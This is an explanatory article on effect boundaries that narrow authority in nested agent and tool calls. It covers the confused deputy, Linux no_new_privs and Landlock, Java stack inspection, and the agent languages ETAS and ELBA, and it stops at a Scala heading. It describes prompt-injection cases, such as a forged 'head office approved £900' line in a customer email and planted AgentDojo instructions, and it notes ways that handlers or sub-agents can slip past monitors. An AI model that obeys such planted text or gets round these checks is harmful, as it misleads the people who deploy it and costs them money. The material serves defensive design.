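# Effect boundaries that only narrow authority in nested agent and tool calls

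## Agents, nested calls and the power to act

An effect boundary is a runtime limit on how a program can affect the outside world during a given call. Such limits matter for AI agents, in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. An agent can pass part of its work to a second agent, which can use a software tool that calls another tool. A step in that chain may change a file or move money, so the system must determine whether the agent or tool taking that step is allowed to do so. One view is that the boundary can only narrow from call to call, so no agent or tool may do more than its caller. Rival views base the power to act on the references a program holds or on the job an agent does.

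The caller is the party that makes a call, and the callee is the agent, tool or program it calls. A call is nested if it starts while an earlier call is still running, as when an agent working for another agent uses a tool.

### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model produces text, which has no effect on the outside world by itself. Developers connect a model to the world through tools, which are pieces of code with a name, a description and a list of the arguments they accept. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs a structured request with the name of a tool and the values to run it with. Ordinary code reads the request, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it and continues.

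OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application executes code with the call's arguments, then sends the output back to the model, which returns either a final answer or more tool calls. The cycle can repeat as needed. One of OpenAI's sample tools issues refunds for lost orders. If a model responds to a customer's message with a call to that tool for £60, no money moves until the application acts on the call, and its developer may have written code that refuses.

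An effect is an action on the world outside the program, such as writing a file, sending an email or paying money. A request is a program asking for an effect, and a commit is the effect taking place. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a programming language for agent systems. The ETAS runtime records requests and commits separately, so if a developer intercepts a program's emails in a dry run, the log still shows that the program asked to send them. A computation's commit authority is the set of effects it is allowed to commit.

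Controls on an agent's actions can sit between request and commit. The format of a tool call gives little protection by itself. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the tool's declared format, which can guarantee that a refund amount is a number but not that the shop owes that amount. Careful tool design gives more protection. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in what the application already knows. For example, if the customer has picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should not take an order number from the model, and code should supply it instead. The model can then request a refund but cannot specify somebody else's order.

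Whose code carries out a tool call depends on the tool. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that developers define and run themselves. Anthropic's servers run web search, page fetching and some other tools, and the model may search and read several times before the developer's application receives a response. A check inside the application usually comes too late for those calls, so the provider has to enforce any limit on them.

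### Agents that start other agents

An agent can start another agent the same way it uses any other tool. In Anthropic's developer toolkit, the main agent calls a tool named Agent and passes it a prompt. The new agent, called a sub-agent, normally begins with a fresh conversation, has its own set of tools and returns only its final message. Anthropic recommends using sub-agents in Claude Code, its coding agent, for side tasks whose search results and logs would otherwise flood the main conversation. Sub-agents can also work in parallel, and a developer can give each one specialised instructions.

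Sub-agents in this toolkit can start their own sub-agents, so a single prompt can grow into a tree of agents. Developers can cap the tree's depth, the number of agents running at once and the total spending, but these caps don't restrict what each agent may do. The parent itself passes down only a prompt, unless the sub-agent is a copy of the parent's conversation. An agent two levels down therefore works from an instruction that another model wrote, and it sees the user's own words only if every agent above it passed them on.

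OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes two ways of joining agents. A main agent can use specialists as tools and stay responsible for the final answer, or it can hand the conversation over to a specialist, such as a billing or refund agent. The first pattern is a nested call in the full sense, with a caller that waits for an answer. After a handoff, it is less clear who the caller is, so a rule that limits callees by their callers is harder to apply.

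All these arrangements are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone places text that looks like an instruction where an agent will read it, such as in an email, on a web page or in a tool's output. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow the planted instruction. The attack can travel along a chain of agents, because a parent agent reads its sub-agent's reply as text too.

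Claude Code scans a sub-agent's final message for text that imitates the software's own control tags or the start of a new turn in the conversation. It alters such text so that the imitation no longer works, but it never removes or rewords anything the sub-agent wrote. It also adds a warning line if the message contains forged tags or mentions permission settings. An ordinary English sentence asking for a refund would pass through unchanged.

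### Permission and authority

Computer security research distinguishes permission from authority. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro define a program's permission as what it may do to the objects it can reach directly, and its authority as every effect it can cause, either directly or through other programs it may interact with. In their example, Alice may read a file on a Unix system and Bob may not. If Alice is allowed to talk to Bob and keeps sending him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission.

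The computer scientist Alan Karp gave a more familiar case on a research mailing list for this field, in the thread that opens with Nicol (2026), *Permity*. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page, but every visitor can see its contents because the server sends them to anyone who asks. Someone who analysed only the permissions could wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets.

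The thread began because David Nicol found the words "permission" and "authority" confusing. He proposed that permission mean what a policy allows and authority mean what the machinery makes possible. Karp and Mark Miller both rejected this. In their usage, permission is the ability to invoke something and authority is what follows from invoking it, and neither word concerns what anyone ought to do. Permission can never exceed authority, because a program can cause anything it may do directly. These informal definitions have been in use for decades. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal versions based on a small model of an object-oriented language.

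Authority is much harder to establish than permission because it depends on how the parties in between behave. If Alice stops copying, Bob loses his authority even though nobody's permissions have changed. Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to bound authority. An analyst can look only at the permissions, which determine who can reach whom, and assume that anything reachable may happen. Or the analyst can also consider the known behaviour of some of the programs, which gives a tighter bound.

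The second method is much less reliable when the chain includes language models, because an agent's behaviour depends on the text it has just read, and some of that text may come from an attacker. A cautious analyst will therefore assume that a hostile email could cause anything the agent is able to request. The analyst can still rely on the ordinary code in the chain. For example, if a refund tool contains a fixed rule against payments above £200, that rule holds whatever the model has read.

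### Hardy's compiler

The best-known case of authority being misused between a caller and a callee is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its optional debugging output. The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX, where it also wrote a file of statistics on which language features people used. To allow this, Tymshare's staff gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory.

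Tymshare's billing records were in that directory too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

No single check had failed, and Hardy shows how little each of the obvious repairs would help. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update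 the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct when it was written, but in Hardy's account it became wrong when the staff added the licence. To notice this, they would have had to examine every place in the compiler that wrote a file.

He traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence. The compiler needed the licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it could not indicate which one a given request relied on. A program tricked in this way into using its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them is called a confused deputy.

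Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call that let a program choose between its two authorities before opening a file. A request for the billing file under the user's authority would then have failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of rights besides file access. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and give the right to use it.

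Limiting every callee to the rights of its caller would have prevented the loss of the billing file, because the user could not have reached the billing records through the compiler. But the compiler could not have written its statistics either, unless Tymshare had given every user the right to write to the statistics file. Hardy seems to have anticipated this, since he reminds readers who want to solve the problem without capabilities that the statistics file needs protection too.

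### An invented example: the shop

In an invented example, an online shop runs a coordinating agent that may read orders, send email and refund up to £200 per call. When a customer complains, the coordinating agent calls a complaints agent, which calls a refund tool. The tool is ordinary code connected to the shop's payment account.

A customer writes that a £60 kettle never arrived. The coordinating agent passes the message to the complaints agent, which reads the order and requests a £60 refund. The refund tool makes the payment, which turns the request into a commit. If the shop restricted the right to refund to the complaints agent, the coordinating agent would lose a permission but keep much of its authority, because it could still bring about a refund by asking for one.

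Suppose the customer's email ends with a line saying that head office has approved a payment of £900. The complaints agent takes the line for an instruction and requests £900, which the payment account can cover. The agent is now in roughly the same position as Hardy's compiler, because a stranger's text is influencing how it uses its power. If the agent has the same limit as its caller, the request fails because that limit is £200. If it can use only what the coordinating agent handed it, the outcome depends on what it received, which might be a reference that allows one refund on the kettle order. If the shop has given the agent its own right to pay up to £1,000 to settle complaints, the payment goes through unless another check stops it. That £1,000 limit would also let the agent help a customer whose £900 washing machine arrived broken, which the £200 limit would not.

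People who write about agent security do not always keep these answers apart. An O'Reilly article by someone developing a protocol for delegation between agents says that a sub-agent should receive strictly fewer permissions than its parent. In the article's payment example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment, and the bookkeeping agent passes the request to a banking agent. The article recommends that only the banking agent have the power to move money, which gives it a permission that its caller lacks. Both recommendations seem cautious, but they lead to different designs in the shop. Should the complaints agent be limited by its caller's authority, by the references it was handed, or by rights of its own?

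## The case that a nested call may only lose authority

The simplest design for the shop limits the complaints agent by its caller. Each callee declares the effects it may need, and the runtime lets it commit only those that its caller could commit too. If B is the boundary of a call and D is the set of effects that a callee declares, then each step down a chain of calls follows the formula

Bₙ₊₁ = Bₙ ∩ Dₙ₊₁

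The symbol ∩ means intersection, or what two sets have in common. B₀ is the first call's boundary, set by a person or a configuration file. A callee gets the authority it declares, minus anything its caller doesn't have. Tan and colleagues put the same rule into ETAS, so a callee cannot acquire actions its caller lacks.

### Why no later call can exceed the first

Every boundary in the chain stays within B₀, however long the chain grows. The proof is by induction. The claim holds for the first call because B₀ is a subset of itself. Now suppose that it holds for call n, so that Bₙ ⊆ B₀. Since Bₙ₊₁ is the intersection of Bₙ with another set, Bₙ₊₁ ⊆ Bₙ. So Bₙ₊₁ ⊆ B₀, and the claim holds for every call.

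The boundary of call n is B₀ ∩ D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ Dₙ. An agent that starts several sub-agents produces a tree of calls, but every path down from the root is a chain, so the proof also applies to the tree.

The proof holds for any declarations, so even if a careless developer declares every effect, the callee gets no more authority than its caller had. But the proof depends on trusted code to compute each boundary and check every commit against it. If the refund tool could reach the payment account by a route the runtime does not check, the formula would not describe what the tool can do.

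### The shop under the rule

Suppose the complaints agent declares refunds of up to £500, and the refund tool declares refunds of up to £50 and order deletion.

| Call | Declares | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | (first call) | read orders, send email, refund up to £200 |
| Complaints agent | read orders, refund up to £500 | read orders, refund up to £200 |
| Refund tool | refund up to £50, delete order | refund up to £50 |

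"Up to £200" stands for the set of refunds of £200 or less, so its intersection with "up to £500" is "up to £200". The complaints agent cannot send email because it did not declare that effect. The refund tool declared "delete order", but neither of its callers could delete orders, so the tool can't either.

With these declarations, the tool can no longer refund the £60 kettle. Its developer can fix that by declaring refunds of up to £200, without any change to the boundaries above it. No declaration would let the tool refund the £900 in the forged approval. However, the limit applies to each refund separately, and a misled agent might request many. To cap the total, the runtime would have to keep a running total across calls.

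### One limit for code nobody has read

Suppose the shop's owner wants to know the largest single refund any part of the system could pay. Under the rule, she can find the answer in the root's boundary. Without the rule, she would need to know every agent and tool that might run and what rights each one had. Tymshare's staff had not managed that kind of review even for Hardy's one compiler.

Reviewing every callee is even less realistic for agents. A model decides during the task which tools to call and what to tell its sub-agents. A tool may come from another company, which can change it after the shop has approved it. Most important, a model that has handled a hundred complaints correctly may still mishandle the next one because of prompt injection. The induction proof doesn't depend on how the callee behaves, so it holds for a misled model or a hostile tool as well as for careful ones.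 I think this is the best argument for the rule, and it is hard to find another control on agents that has this property and needs so little analysis.

An agent also needs no permission to narrow the authority it passes on. A runtime could safely let a misled agent choose the boundaries of its own sub-agents, because the runtime would intersect each chosen boundary with the agent's own, which can only take rights away.

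### Programs that cannot gain rights: Linux

Operating systems have the same problem when one program starts another. On Linux, a process starts a new program with the execve system call, which can give the program privileges the process didn't have. The usual case is a setuid program, which runs with the rights of the file's owner rather than those of the user who started it.

A parent can abuse such a program by tampering with its surroundings. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* gives the example of chroot, which changes the directory a process treats as the top of the file system. Linux denies chroot to ordinary users because a privileged program started afterwards could read a forged password file. Kernel developers had added several such protections one at a time before Linux 3.5 introduced a general one, a flag called no_new_privs that any process can set on itself.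 Its descendants inherit the flag, and no process can unset it. Once the flag is set, execve gives a new program no power that the process could not have used without the call, so a setuid program runs without its owner's rights.

no_new_privs keeps a started program's boundary within its parent's but removes no authority. Landlock, a security feature that first appeared in Linux 5.13, can remove it. A process writes a set of rules, for example that it may read and run files under one directory, and asks the kernel to enforce them. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains that each request adds a layer. A layer grants access to a file if at least one of its rules does, and the process gets access only if every layer grants it. Children inherit their parent's layers, and a process can add layers but never remove them. Salaün (2022), in *Landlock LSM*, describes the result as the intersection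 of the current constraints and the new rules. If a parent may write only in a temporary folder and its child adds a layer that permits writing anywhere, the child can still write only in that folder.

Any process may use Landlock without an administrator's approval. Its design accounts for the possibility that an attacker already controls the process setting the rules.

The kernel also has to close routes around the layers. A restricted process could gain wider rights by taking control of an unrestricted one through Linux's debugging interface, so Landlock permits this only if the target's rights are no wider than those of the process taking control. But Landlock's file restrictions do not apply to files that a process opened before it restricted itself, and no_new_privs does not stop a process from receiving an open file from another. Landlock also has a limit of 16 layers. A program that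 has inherited 16 gets an error if it tries to add another, which could become a nuisance in a deep tree of agents if each added its own.

Narrowing authority while also allowing privilege gains can be worse than doing either alone. A process with administrator rights can use Landlock without setting no_new_privs. Salaün warns that a setuid program started from such a process would run with raised privileges under restrictions it may not expect, and could become a confused deputy.

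### Java's search of the call stack

Java applied the rule inside a single running program. In the 1990s, web browsers ran applets, small programs downloaded from web pages, alongside Java's own trusted libraries. The original security policy gave all downloaded code the same fixed rights. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) describes the more flexible mechanism that Netscape, Microsoft and Sun then adopted. The mechanism uses the call stack, the list of calls that have started but not finished. Each entry, or frame, is labelled with the supplier of its code, and a local policy determines which rights that supplier's code has.

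Before a program does something dangerous, such as opening a file, the check goes through the stack from newest frame to oldest. It refuses the action as soon as it finds a frame whose code lacks the necessary right. If it reaches the end of the stack without finding one, Sun's and Microsoft's versions allow the action and Netscape's refuses it.

*Stack Inspection* (Fournet and Gordon, 2002) shows that the basic form of this check computes the intersection of the rights of all the callers on the stack. This is the formula above, except that the policy supplies each callee's set instead of the callee declaring it. In the paper's example, library code has rights to the screen and to files, while applets have a right to the screen only. An applet asks a library function to display a file called "secrets", and that function calls a second library function to read the file. The check finds that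 the display function has the file right but the applet does not, so the read fails. A check that looked only at the immediate caller would have let the applet see the file.

The check fails if the stack does not record which function called which. Compilers often discard a function's frame when its last action is to call another function. Fournet and Gordon show that if the applet's frame is discarded this way, the read succeeds, which is why most implementations restrict this optimisation. A handoff between agents is similar because the first agent leaves the conversation, and a runtime that considered only active agents would no longer apply the first agent's limit.

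As a remedy, Wallach and Felten propose passing the current security state to every function as an extra argument instead of reconstructing it from the stack. They also extend the idea to calls between machines. The receiving machine treats the rights it is sent as claims made by the caller's machine, so a false claim gives the caller no more authority than the receiver already trusts that machine with.

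Results are harder to control than calls. In another of Fournet and Gordon's examples, a trusted function asks an applet for a file name. The applet returns "secrets" and finishes, so its stack frame is gone by the time the trusted function displays the file, and the check passes. The proof still holds, because the trusted function stayed within its own boundary. But the applet's boundary limited only its permission, not its authority, which included what its answer could cause its caller to do. In the shop, the complaints agent cannot send email, but its reply might lead the coordinating agent to send one, which would fall under the root's boundary rather than the complaints agent's.

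Fournet and Gordon also develop stricter versions in which a restriction stays attached to the results of untrusted code. In the strictest version, untrusted code cannot affect whether a dangerous operation takes place. They expect this version to be much harder to implement by searching the stack.

### Why Java needed an exception

Strict intersection would have stopped some of Java's own libraries from working. Fournet and Gordon describe a library function that draws on the screen and writes to a log file, which developers use to study its performance. When an applet calls the function, the check finds the applet on the stack and refuses the write, even though the applet did not request logging. Letting applets write files would fix the logging but expose the user's files to every applet.

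Java therefore lets trusted code override the check with doPrivileged, which Netscape called enablePrivilege and Fournet and Gordon call grant. In Wallach and Felten's account, a function marks its own stack frame for a particular right. When the search reaches that frame, it stops and allows the action without checking older callers. The mark disappears when the function returns.

Fournet and Gordon give the override an exact form. Let B be the rights in force, R the rights that the policy gives the function's code, and G the rights that the function wants to switch on. Inside the override, the rights in force become

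B ∪ (G ∩ R)

where ∪ joins two sets together. For the library function called by an applet, B is {screen}, R is {screen, file} and G is {file}, so the result is {screen, file}. If the applet tries the same thing, R is only {screen}, G ∩ R is empty, and it gains nothing.

The new set can be larger than B, so the induction step fails. The limit on an applet now depends on how carefully programmers wrote every function that uses the override. In one harmless example from Fournet and Gordon, a function uses the file right to read the operating system's version, which any applet may know, from a fixed file. If the programmer had let the caller choose the file name, an applet could have read "secrets", and the function would have had the same flaw as Hardy's compiler. Someone has to read these functions to find out which are safe, which was unnecessary under the strict rule.

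The shop would soon run into the same difficulty if its refund tool had to record each payment in the accounts. The coordinating agent has no reason to write in the accounts, so under the strict rule the tool could not do so either. The owner could add that right to the root's boundary and to the complaints agent's declaration, but then two agents that read strangers' email would be allowed to alter the accounts.

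## Effect boundaries as a rule of a programming language

Linux and Java apply their limits while a program runs. A compiler can apply some limits earlier, by comparing what each function declares with what its callers allow and rejecting the program if the two conflict. Tan and colleagues designed ETAS to do this for agents. An ETAS program consists of agents, tools and flows, which are ordinary functions that connect agents and tools. The signature of each includes a row, the set of effects that may pass from it to its caller.

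The paper's two versions treat nested calls differently. The July 2026 version defines the effect boundary and describes boundaries as narrowing commit authority, but its formal rules keep a single boundary fixed throughout a run. Narrowing at a nested call appears only in the prose, so the theorems do not establish it. In the November version, each call can have its own check, which the runtime adds to those already in force for its callers.

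In one of the July examples, a research agent has four tools, for searching the web, searching papers, reading a repository and querying a database. The flow that calls it narrows the agent's authority with a contract called LiteratureOnly, which permits paper searches and forbids the other three tools. The compiler could then leave those three out of the model's prompt during that call, but this was still a plan in July. By November the compiler could trim tool lists to what a workflow needs, which cut the tokens sent to the model by 16.7% over 12 test workflows.

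### What the compiler checks

Tan and colleagues explain the language with a small code-review program. An agent called Reviewer reads a repository and proposes a patch. A flow called apply asks a person to approve the patch and, if they do, requests the write. Reviewer's row contains only Repo.read, while apply's row contains Approval.request and Repo.apply.

When one function calls another, the compiler adds the callee's row to the caller's. If the caller declared less than the total, the program does not compile. Under the intersection formula, the shop's refund tool declared "delete order" but ran without that right. In ETAS, the shop's program would not compile until a developer removed the declaration or added order deletion to the rows of both agents above the tool. The compiler catches the mistake before any customer contacts the shop, but a hurried developer may clear the error by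 widening every row up the chain.

A row has no order, so it cannot express a rule such as "ask before writing". For that ETAS has trace contracts, which govern the sequence of requests. The contract on apply is

ApprovedApply = Approval.request >> Repo.apply

and it means that no write request may come before the first approval request. The compiler turns the contract into a monitor, a small machine with a few states. This one starts in a state where nobody has asked for approval. An approval request moves it to a second state, in which it accepts further requests of both kinds. A write request in the first state moves it to a rejecting state that it never leaves.

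The compiler also works out which sequences of requests a function might make and runs the monitor over all of them. If none reaches the rejecting state, the compiler has proved that the function satisfies its contract, and the runtime can skip the check. If all of them do, the compiler rejects the program. If only some do, as when a function asks and then writes on one branch but writes and then asks on the other, the compiler accepts the function but keeps the monitor for run time.

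When a call begins, the runtime adds the callee's monitor on top of its callers' monitors, and it removes that monitor when the callee returns. A request is allowed only if every active monitor accepts it, so adding a monitor can only further restrict requests, as adding a layer does in Landlock. Each monitor also takes into account only the requests made since its own call began. If a parent obtains approval and then calls a separate flow under ApprovedApply, that flow must request approval again before it writes, because the parent's request was made before the flow's monitor was added.

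### From request to commit

Tan and colleagues give exact conditions for a requested effect to commit. In the table, op is the effect and v is the values that come with it. A monitor's current state is q, δ gives its next state, and ∅ is the rejecting state. E is the code surrounding the request, ε_b is the boundary, and t is the log of events so far.

| Condition | Meaning | If it does not hold |
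|---|---|---|
| δ(q, op) ≠ ∅ | every active monitor accepts the request | the program stops and the log records a denial |
| op ∉ dom(E) | no handler for this effect surrounds the request | the handler supplies an answer and this request does not commit |
| op ∈ ε_b | the effect lies inside the boundary | the program stops without a commit |
| grant(op(v), t) | the host allows this effect with these values | the program stops without a commit |

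The host is the trusted software that directly accesses files, accounts and networks. If all four conditions hold, the host tries to carry out the effect, and the log records a commit if it succeeds. If a payment service is down, for example, the result is a failure instead of a commit.

The boundary check depends only on the kind of effect. In the formal language, an effect consists of a name and possibly some fixed type arguments, as in Tickets.write&lt;Sandbox&gt;, so a row can contain "refund" but not "refund up to £200". The host's grant handles the amount, because it receives the values and the log. The host could also use the log to keep a running total of refunds. But the formal log holds only requests, handled requests, commits and denials, and none of these entries identifies the agent that made the request. To give two agents different refund limits, the shop would have to declare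 two effects, such as a small refund and a large one.

Theorem 3 of the November version connects these checks with the compiler's work. Let a complete program have row ε and request summary A, the set of request sequences that the compiler considers possible, and let ε ⊆ ε_b. Then for every finite run with log t,

reqs(t) ∈ Pref(A) and commits(t) ⊆ ε

Here reqs(t) is the sequence of accepted requests, and Pref(A) contains every sequence in A and all of its prefixes, to cover runs that stop early. The second half is the part that matters for authority, because it means no run commits an effect outside the program's row. This holds whatever a model returns, because the agent's surrounding code checks each tool call the model proposes against a list of permitted tools before making it.

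The proof assumes complete mediation, meaning that every effect on the outside world goes through these checks and the host reports every effect it causes. Suppose the shop's payment library also emails the customer a receipt whenever it pays a refund. If the library's developers never declared the email, the log would contain only the refund, and the theorem would not cover the email. A compiler cannot detect such an omission in code it does not compile.

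### A write that never commits

A handler is code that intercepts a requested effect and supplies a local answer. Tan and colleagues define a handler, DryRun, that intercepts Repo.apply and, without writing anything, lets the program continue as if the write had succeeded. The main flow of their example runs apply under DryRun.

The call first activates the monitor for ApprovedApply. The flow then requests approval, which the monitor accepts. DryRun does not handle approval requests, so this one goes to the host, and a real person has to answer. If that person says yes, apply requests the write. The monitor accepts this too, because an approval request came first, but DryRun intercepts it. The log records a write request and a handled event, and the repository does not change.

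The compiler's calculation for the main flow follows the same steps. If ε is the row of the handled code, H the effects that the handler intercepts and ε_h the effects of the handler itself, the row of the whole expression is

(ε ∖ H) ∪ ε_h

where ∖ removes one set from another. For apply under DryRun, ε is {Approval.request, Repo.apply}, H is {Repo.apply} and ε_h is empty, which leaves {Approval.request}. So main can call a function whose row includes a write although its own row does not.

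The callee here declares more effects than its caller's row contains, but this doesn't break the rule that a callee gets no more than its caller, because the rule in ETAS limits commits. The callee can commit only the effects that no handler intercepts, and the compiler includes all of those in the caller's row. Comparing only the declared rows would wrongly classify a harmless preview as a breach.

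Requests need a separate limit for the same reason. Suppose someone adds a write to Reviewer and wraps it in the DryRun handler. Reviewer's row is still {Repo.read}, so a check on rows would miss the change. If another developer later removed the handler, Reviewer would try to alter the repository. Reviewer's contract permits only model queries and reads, and it applies even to handled requests, so the compiler rejects the added write at once.

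### What a callee can trigger through a handler

A handler can ignore a request, but it can also cause effects of its own. It runs outside the function that made the request. While it runs, the runtime suspends the monitors inside the handled code, including the callee's, and restores them when the callee continues. A callee can therefore trigger an effect that its contract forbids if a caller has installed a handler that produces that effect.

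The shop could use this for its payment records. The refund tool could request an effect called "note payment" instead of writing to the accounts itself. The shop's main program, which can access the accounts, would install a handler that turns each request into one entry with a fixed layout. Both agents would have "note payment" in their rows, but neither could write to the accounts directly.

Java's doPrivileged served a similar purpose and carried a similar risk. If the handler let the tool choose which account to write to, a misled agent could damage records it has no right to touch, as Tymshare's customer did through the compiler. Unlike in Java, the handler's effects count towards the row of the flow that installed it, so Theorem 3 still holds for the whole program and a handler cannot exceed the rights of the code around it. The callee's permission stays within its contract, but its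 authority extends to whatever the handlers above it will do on request.

Handlers can also mislead the callee. A caller may install one that answers "yes" to every approval request without asking anyone. ApprovedApply accepts the write that follows, because its monitor counts approval requests whether or not a person saw them. One request also permits any number of later writes, including writes of other patches. The contract alone therefore gives a developer a rule about the order of events but no evidence of consent. Tan and colleagues leave that check to the host, whose grant is supposed to verify that somebody consented to the particular patch.

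### When "and" widens a contract

An ETAS contract consists of clauses joined by &. A plus sign allows an effect, and a minus sign forbids one. A contract starts from an empty list of allowed effects, so any effect it does not mention is forbidden.

Most readers would expect & to mean that both sides must hold. For allowed effects it does the opposite, because the compiler collects the effects with plus signs from both sides into a single list. Suppose that the shop's two agents have these contracts:

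| Contract | Allowed requests |
|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | read orders, send email |
| Complaints agent | read orders, refund |
| Both joined with & | read orders, send email, refund |
| Both as separate monitors | read orders |

If a developer joined the two contracts to enforce both limits, the result would be wider than either contract. If each contract stays on its own agent, the runtime stacks two monitors and allows only what both contracts permit.

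Ordering clauses have the same property, since "approval before write" also adds both effects to the allowed list. Someone who joined ApprovedApply to the reviewer's contract as an extra precaution would permit the reviewer to write, as long as it asked for approval first. A minus clause avoids this because it removes an effect even if another clause allows it. LiteratureOnly, the July contract for paper searches, uses minus clauses to list its forbidden tools.

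Tan and colleagues intended the language to work this way, and they prove that the monitor accepts exactly the sequences that the clauses describe. It is still an awkward choice for a security language, because the theorems guarantee only that a program obeys its contract. If a contract accidentally allows refunds, the monitor will accept them.

### What the tests of ETAS cover

Tan and colleagues tested the checks on six short programs. The compiler accepted the two valid programs and rejected the other four, which contained deliberate faults such as a missing approval, a reversed order or a forbidden write hidden behind a handler. The evaluation also includes 419,712 monitor comparisons.

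For a larger test, they wrote Nomo, a 7,671-line coding agent in ETAS, and examined the part that decides which files to read. They ran it through ten scenarios with scripted model replies and tool results. Four scenarios finished normally and six ended in a refusal at the expected point. The history of requests was correct in all ten.

These correctness tests provide some evidence that the compiler and runtime follow the published rules. They involve no attacker, and no live model chose the next step. The ten scenarios contain 19 requests for model replies, file reads and searches, none of which would change anything. Tan and colleagues cite bug reports in which sub-agents of real products escaped their parents' restrictions, but they did not rebuild those products in ETAS to see whether the failures would disappear.

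A further experiment kept the contracts fixed while agents rewrote their own code. An agent could edit its prompts, its choice of tools and how it processed results, but not its boundary, its trace contract or its access to the host. Each new version had to compile before it ran. Over five rounds, a financial agent's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.9% on 256 questions, and a patent agent's rose from 30% to 72% on 50 questions. Agents could evidently improve within a fixed boundary, but these two only answered questions, so they had little reason to seek wider authority.

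### Narrower types for sub-agents in Haskell

Existing languages can enforce a similar rule if their types record effects. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses Haskell, where the type of an expression shows whether running it can affect the outside world. In its system, ELBA (called TypeGuard in the May 2026 version), a developer calls an agent like any other function. The model responds with a Haskell program, and ELBA runs the program only if it has the type that the surrounding code requires. Otherwise the model receives the compiler's error message and tries again.

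Suppose a calculator agent must return a plain integer, and a user asks it to delete all files on the server and then compute a factorial. If the model writes code that deletes files, that code has an input/output type instead of the integer type, so ELBA never runs it, even if the developer did not anticipate the attack.

Developers can also define types that allow only certain effects. For example, an agent that compiles bibliographies has the type BibIO, which lets it search the DBLP database, fetch an entry and append a fetched entry to a file, so it can write only entries that come from DBLP. In a test on 100 computer science topics, none of this agent's 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with a web search tool.

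The code that a model writes may call another agent. A sub-agent call inside a BibIO program must fit the type BibIO, so the sub-agent has the same restrictions as its parent. The parent may choose a stricter type, such as one without any effects, but if it chooses one that allows unrestricted input and output, its own program no longer compiles. ETAS needs a row for each callee, whereas ELBA infers the limit from where the call appears. The drawback is that a sub-agent gets all of its parent's authority unless the parent, which is also a model, gives it less.

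Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the host language guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds for programs with agent calls. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, type-checks the answer and runs it. Since that answer may contain more agent calls, the proof is by induction on how deeply they may nest. At depth zero a call returns nothing, and each further level relies on the levels below. The theorem requires the developer's own code to be in the same language, because checking the model's code guarantees nothing about unchecked code around it.

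Zhou and colleagues tested security on the Slack tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads. The test pairs user tasks with attacks in 105 combinations. All four models in the study resisted every attack even without ELBA's policies, so the standard test could not show whether the policies helped. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a sub-agent's whole prompt with the attacker's text whenever the sub-agent encountered that text. They ran all the combinations seven times.

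Without policies, between 114 and 310 of the 735 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none did. The benchmark had scored 29 runs as security failures, but the researchers reviewed them by hand and found that the scores were wrong. The policies also blocked legitimate work, reducing the number of completed tasks from 494–558 to 294–351.

The policy in this test does more than limit authority at each call. It uses LIO, an established Haskell library that labels data with its source. When an agent reads untrusted data, its privileges drop mid-run to those of the data's source. A parent agent can have a sub-agent read the data in isolation and return a sealed result, which the parent can pass to a tool without looking inside. This handles the risk that a callee's reply may mislead its caller, which a limit on the callee leaves unaddressed. The test is therefore good evidence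 for tracking where data came from, but it provides less evidence about what the narrowing of types achieves by itself.

### Tracking effects or tracking references

ETAS and ELBA classify code by the effects it may have. A language can instead track which code holds the references that make effects possible. In *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems*, Bao and Rompf (2025) compare minimal versions of the two approaches by how many harmless programs each can recognise as harmless. They prove that neither recognises every harmless program that the other does.

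Effect systems can distinguish using a reference from mentioning it more easily than systems that only track references. Suppose the coordinating agent puts a reference to the refund tool in a message but never calls the tool. An effect system can show that this agent issues no refunds. A system that only tracks references has more trouble, because the agent holds a reference to a tool that could issue them. Reference tracking has an advantage with code that runs whatever function its caller supplies. Such code can do no harm until it is given a dangerous function, and reference tracking expresses this without the extra type parameters that effect systems tend to need.

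Another of Bao and Rompf's examples is a function that has no effect when called but returns a reference to something that can be changed. If the refund tool returned a live connection to the payment account, the call itself would commit nothing, so a limit on that call would block nothing. The danger would begin when somebody used the connection. ETAS covers the case where the tool returns a function, because the function's type includes its effects and the compiler adds them to its caller's row. Bao and Rompf propose a system that tracks both the effects of running code and the abilities of the values it produces.

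Wyvern, a research language built on object capabilities, also combines the two ideas. A Wyvern module can declare an effect and publish an upper bound on it while keeping its definition hidden. The shop could then check a supplier's refund module against a limit without seeing how the module works. Research on Wyvern also showed how to bound the effects of code that has no effect declarations, based on the capabilities it receives. That would suit tools from outside suppliers, who may never write an ETAS row.

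### Capture checking in Scala

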